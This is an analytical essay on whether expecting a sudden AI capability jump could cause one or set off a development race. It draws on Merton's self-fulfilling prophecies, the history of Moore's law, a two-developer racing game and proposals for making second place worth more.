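Merton also mentions the opposite case, which he calls a suicidal prophecy. The prediction doesn't come true because people change their behaviour in response to it.

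A prophecy is self-fulfilling in Merton's sense only if the belief is false at first. If AI would jump anyway, because of some undiscovered insight or a large enough r, people who predict a jump are simply right. To show that their belief caused the jump, one would need to know what would have happened without the belief.

Merton could make that comparison in one of his cases. Many white trade unionists in the United States wanted to keep Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few ways to get a job other than breaking strikes, so many did. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions later admitted Black workers. Nobody has a comparison like this for AI.

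### How a forecast became a production schedule

Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum judges that Moore's law became a self-fulfilling prophecy and one of the industry's driving principles.

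The main mechanism was coordination. A new generation of chips needs new materials and manufacturing equipment from many companies, and suppliers can have their machines ready if they know what size of component to expect and when. From 1992 the American industry published a shared plan, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set out what the industry would need over the next fifteen years. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the plan became international in 1998 and continued until 2016.

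Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how the planners came to rely on Moore's law. The 1994 roadmap assumed that chips would become four times as complex every three years, or about a thousand times as complex over fifteen years. Many experts doubted that the industry could keep this up. But the planners couldn't agree on how progress would slow, so they based the roadmap on Moore's law anyway.

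Historians differ on how deliberately Moore used his law to drive innovation. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that he designed it to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors, and that he and his associates promoted it because Intel depended on other companies to keep pace. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes the law's role as more accidental. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anyone was planning a business around the 1975 version. Mollick also argues that the law looks so accurate partly because people kept revising it. For memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, he found a doubling time of about 26 months.

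The forecast may also have had less influence than either account suggests. In Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, the chip executive Walden Rhines attributes the trend to a learning curve, the tendency of costs to fall by a fixed percentage whenever an industry doubles the total amount it has ever made. The cost of an electronic switch had followed such a curve since vacuum tubes, long before Moore's forecast. The two explanations are compatible, because a learning curve links cost to the amount produced, and a shared schedule can affect how quickly companies produce that amount.

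Even if Moore's law was a self-fulfilling forecast, it was a forecast of steady progress. Equipment makers could prepare for chips with components 30 per cent smaller in three years' time, but nobody can schedule a jump that depends on an unknown insight. AI's equivalent of Moore's law, if it has one, is probably the expectation that larger training runs will keep producing better models. That expectation leads companies to order the chips and power stations for the next run, which encourages fast growth along a trend.

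### Why expecting a jump could start a race

A forecast of a jump could still change developers' behaviour by changing what they think they will lose if they come second. In a simple game that illustrates this, two equally good developers each choose whether to work carefully or rush. The first to finish gets a prize worth V₁, the second gets one worth V₂, and rushing reduces a developer's payoff by c. A developer that rushes alone always finishes first, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of doing so.

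Rushing against a careful rival turns an even chance of winning into a certainty. Rushing against a rival that also rushes turns certain defeat into an even chance. Either way, the developer's chance of winning rises by half, so rushing pays when

(V₁ − V₂)/2 > c

Suppose V₁ is 10 and c is 2. If developers expect smooth progress, second place might be worth 9, because the runner-up will have a nearly equal product a few months later. If they expect a jump that leaves the loser too far behind to catch up, second place might be worth 0. The table gives each developer's average payoff.

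| | Second place worth 9 | Second place worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 9.5 each | 5 each |
| Only one rushes | 8 for the one that rushes, 9 for the other | 8 for the one that rushes, 0 for the other |
| Both rush | 7.5 each | 3 each |

When second place is worth 9, half the difference between the prizes is 0.5, which is less than the cost of rushing, so both developers stay careful. When second place is worth 0, half the difference is 5, and both rush. Each then gets 3, although each would have got 5 if both had been careful.

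The developers' beliefs are enough to produce this change, whether or not a jump occurs. Even if they are uncertain, they will rush if they put the chance of a jump above one in three and expect second place to be worth 9 without one.

In this version, a developer doesn't need to guess what its rival will do, because the same choice is best either way. That changes if rushing is dangerous. Suppose second place is worth nothing, a careful winner's AI is always safe, and a rushed winner's AI may cause a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing. If the chance of disaster is below 30 per cent, rushing is still best whatever the rival does. Above 60 per cent, it is never worthwhile. Between those figures, each developer does best by making the same choice as its rival, so whether both rush or both are careful depends on what each expects the other to do. As in Merton's example of war,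 expecting a race is enough to start one.

The game leaves out a great deal, including any chance to talk, sign agreements or see what the rival is doing. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues includes more teams and lets each choose how careful to be. The game also assumes that anyone who believes in a jump believes the loser gets nothing, but second place might still be worth a lot if several laboratories made the same jump within weeks of one another.

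### Is AI that kind of race?

Scott Alexander makes a similar point without the mathematics in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten. He notes that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has it. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. In terms of the game, coming second in developing these technologies was worth nearly as much as coming first.

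When the United States built the atomic bomb, its enemies had nothing comparable, whereas its stealth bombers left them with aircraft that were only somewhat worse. Alexander thinks AI will generally be more like the stealth bomber, since a developer two years behind still has a model, only a weaker one. He makes an exception for a hard takeoff, in which AI that crosses some threshold improves itself so quickly that nobody else can catch up.

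Alexander accuses some people of inconsistency. They dismiss worries about controlling AI because it is just another technology, then reject any delay because their country must win the race. If AI is like electricity, a delay does little harm. If it could go from slightly superhuman to almost unlimited power overnight, winning matters enormously, but the danger is also enormous, because the builders would have no chance to test the intermediate versions. Everyone Alexander knows who believes in such a takeoff also expects it to end in disaster.

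Alexander's exception is probably too narrow, because smooth progress can also make second place worth little if it is fast enough to turn a week's lead into a large lead in capability. People who expect fast progress could therefore start a race even if they don't expect a jump.

The clearest official call for such a race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of the commission's 32 recommendations was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters report by Tong, quotes commissioner Jacob Helberg as saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Another commissioner, Michael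 Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and it was critical for the United States to get there first.

Both commissioners gave the kind of reason the game describes, that coming first was worth far more than coming second. Neither based the argument on a sudden jump in ability. The proposal was also less centralised than its name suggests. Kuiken expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies and left the details to the executive branch. Tong reports that the commission stressed partnerships with business but gave no specific investment plan. Such a programme could pay several rival companies, as the American government does when it buys weapons. Two years later, competing companies still build the leading American systems.

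### Does racing make a jump more likely?

Racing would probably make AI progress faster, but a jump needs something more, such as a threshold, a very large insight or an overhang. A race could help to create or remove these conditions.

A frightened government might merge its laboratories, which would cause one modest step in progress. It might instead make them work in secret, which would only make progress look more sudden. Developers in a hurry might also skip intermediate model sizes, which would make individual steps larger.

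But racing also uses up overhangs. Suppose the world has enough chips for a training run 64 times as large as any so far. Companies that race one another and quadruple their largest run every year will use up the surplus in three years, with runs 4, 16 and then 64 times as large. If nobody hurries, the surplus stays available until one developer uses it all at once. Companies that search hard for better algorithms use up easy ideas in the same way, so fewer are left to be discovered together later.

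However, a race also leads companies to build more data centres. If somebody then discovered a much more efficient kind of AI, it could use those data centres. Racing therefore makes a jump from known methods less likely, but it may make a jump from a newly discovered method larger.

The chip industry provides some evidence on whether competition rewards leaps. In 1991 nearly a hundred people from American companies, universities and government met to plan how to get about one generation ahead of the forecasts by 2000. According to Spencer and Seidel, the industry generally thought it could speed up the technology but questioned whether the gain would be worth the money. The roadmap drawn up the following year returned to the historical trend, with components of the size the group had wanted by 2000 scheduled for 2004.

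Around 1980, American manufacturers of memory chips tried to get ahead by building experimental techniques into their 64K chips to prepare for the next generation, but they ran into unexpected problems. Japanese companies made smaller improvements to their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier, and by 1983 controlled three quarters of the world market for this type of memory. Mollick concludes that companies lost out to competitors when they tried to go faster than Moore's law as well as when they went slower.

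The Japanese companies had also pooled some of their work. From 1976 to 1979, their government brought five electronics companies into joint research partnerships and paid 40 per cent of the cost, about a quarter of a billion dollars. This helped them catch up with the Americans, and the next generation of chips arrived on schedule, with no jump past the trend. But the companies kept competing to sell chips, so we can learn little from this case about a single project with no rivals.

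Memory chips also differ from AGI in that a company that lost one generation could try again with the next. If the first company to reach some distant level of AI took everything, a risky leap might be worth a long delay. But a rival taking smaller steps could still get there first, as the Japanese companies did with memory chips.

The Manhattan Project is the case that best fits the idea of a race leading to a jump. But fear of a German bomb mainly affected when the jump happened, because physics determined how large the jump was.

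The overall effect of belief depends on how much it encourages racing and on how racing changes the chance of a jump. In an invented example, belief in a jump raises the chance of an all-out race from 50 to 80 per cent. If a jump has a 10 per cent chance without a race and 14 per cent with one, belief raises the overall chance of a jump from 12 to 13.2 per cent. If the chance with a race is instead 6 per cent, because companies use up overhangs sooner, belief lowers the overall chance from 8 to 6.8 per cent, and the prophecy is slightly self-defeating. Even a strong effect on racing may therefore hardly change the odds of a jump.

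### Who benefits from calling it inevitable?

Critics of inevitability mostly worry about its effects on money and power. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which investors put money into AI because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own leading companies. Other approaches to AI lose money and staff, and the future comes to match the prediction because the prediction attracted the resources.

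O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the belief that AGI is inevitable suits the companies building it. If people believe AGI is coming anyway, they stop asking whether anyone should build it, and the firms closest to it can present themselves as the only responsible guardians. He also argues that talk of a race with China makes restraint look unpatriotic. Investors keep the profits if the promised breakthroughs arrive, but the public may bear much of the cost if they don't.

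This explains how belief in AGI could bring AGI sooner, but not how belief in a jump could cause a jump. Investors who expected only steady growth in a very profitable product would also pay for data centres. O'Sullivan also notes that, since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, while the predicted date keeps getting later. That argument has dated quickly, since most forecasts moved to earlier dates in 2026 as AI solved famous problems in mathematics.

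Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separate the risks of talking about a race from those of having one. They worry, among other things, that developers would have a reason to cut corners. They also point out that the talk partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a limited pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. This makes it hard to tell whether the talk causes a race, because a government may be talking about one that has already begun.

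Some people also say that centralisation is inevitable, and conclude that it would be better to build a well-designed single project now than a bad one later. An official who acted on this argument would help to make it true. Hadshar and Davidson answer the main reasons for it in an appendix to their Forethought note:

- Training may become so expensive that fewer projects can afford it, but this doesn't have to reduce the number to one. If AGI costs $100 billion to develop and the market is worth $250 billion, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition law also works against a monopoly.
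- A self-improving AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Governments could try to prevent this through outside oversight, or by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.
- Governments will want to be involved for reasons of national security, but they can hire contractors or form partnerships without merging anything.

They also suggest making the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Weights are the numbers set in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, so a model trained with a tenth as much is about eleven months behind. If progress became ten times faster, the permitted lead would shrink to about five weeks.

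### When a warning leads to caution

Taking a jump seriously can also make people more careful. In the version of the game with a risk of disaster, developers who think a rushed AI is more than 60 per cent likely to end in catastrophe will be careful even if second place is worth nothing. People who believe in a jump but think it would be safe have the strongest reason to race.

If OpenAI's disputed account is right, it held back GPT-2 because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly, which would be an example of belief leading to caution. Fear of rapid self-improvement was also behind much of the support for a slowdown in 2026. The employees' open letter, OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's six-week delay all came from people who thought AI might soon improve very quickly. Even Smith concedes that enough fear could produce a slowdown.

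Telling people that nothing is inevitable may have little effect by itself. Merton doubted that education alone could end a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the beliefs behind it grow out of social conditions. Changing those conditions can work instead, as it did with bank runs. After the United States created federal deposit insurance in 1933, ordinary depositors no longer lost their savings by being last in the queue, so they had much less reason to run even when they heard a rumour.

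The equivalent for AI would be to make second place worth more. If rules on sharing reduced the value of first place in the game from 10 to 9 and raised that of second place from 0 to 7, half the difference would be 1, which is less than a developer would lose by rushing. Both developers would then stay careful even if they were sure a jump was coming. Hadshar and Davidson's proposals on access and weights would have this effect, but only if developers trusted the government to enforce them against a project that had just pulled far ahead.

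### How much have beliefs changed decisions?

There is little direct evidence that belief in a jump has changed what companies or governments do. The commission's recommendation shows that officials cited the advantage of coming first as a reason for a national project, but not that this belief led to spending or mergers that would not have happened otherwise. OpenAI has more directly linked a decision about GPT-2 to a belief in a sudden jump, but it gave that explanation years later, and the decision was to hold the model back.

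Studies of AI rhetoric mostly analyse texts. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared manifestos by three groups: people who fear that AGI could cause a catastrophe, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics who emphasise the harm it already does. They found that the groups make different assumptions about the future and about how much control people have over it, and they argue that such stories could narrow the range of policies governments consider. Their comparison does not show whether any government decided differently because of what these groups wrote.

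Expectations of rapid progress rose during 2026, and some companies became more cautious while still competing hard. But the models also improved greatly over the same months, so it is unclear whether executives were responding to the expectations or to the new evidence. The chip roadmaps remain the best-documented case of a forecast guiding a whole industry, and they helped to produce decades of steady progress rather than a jump.
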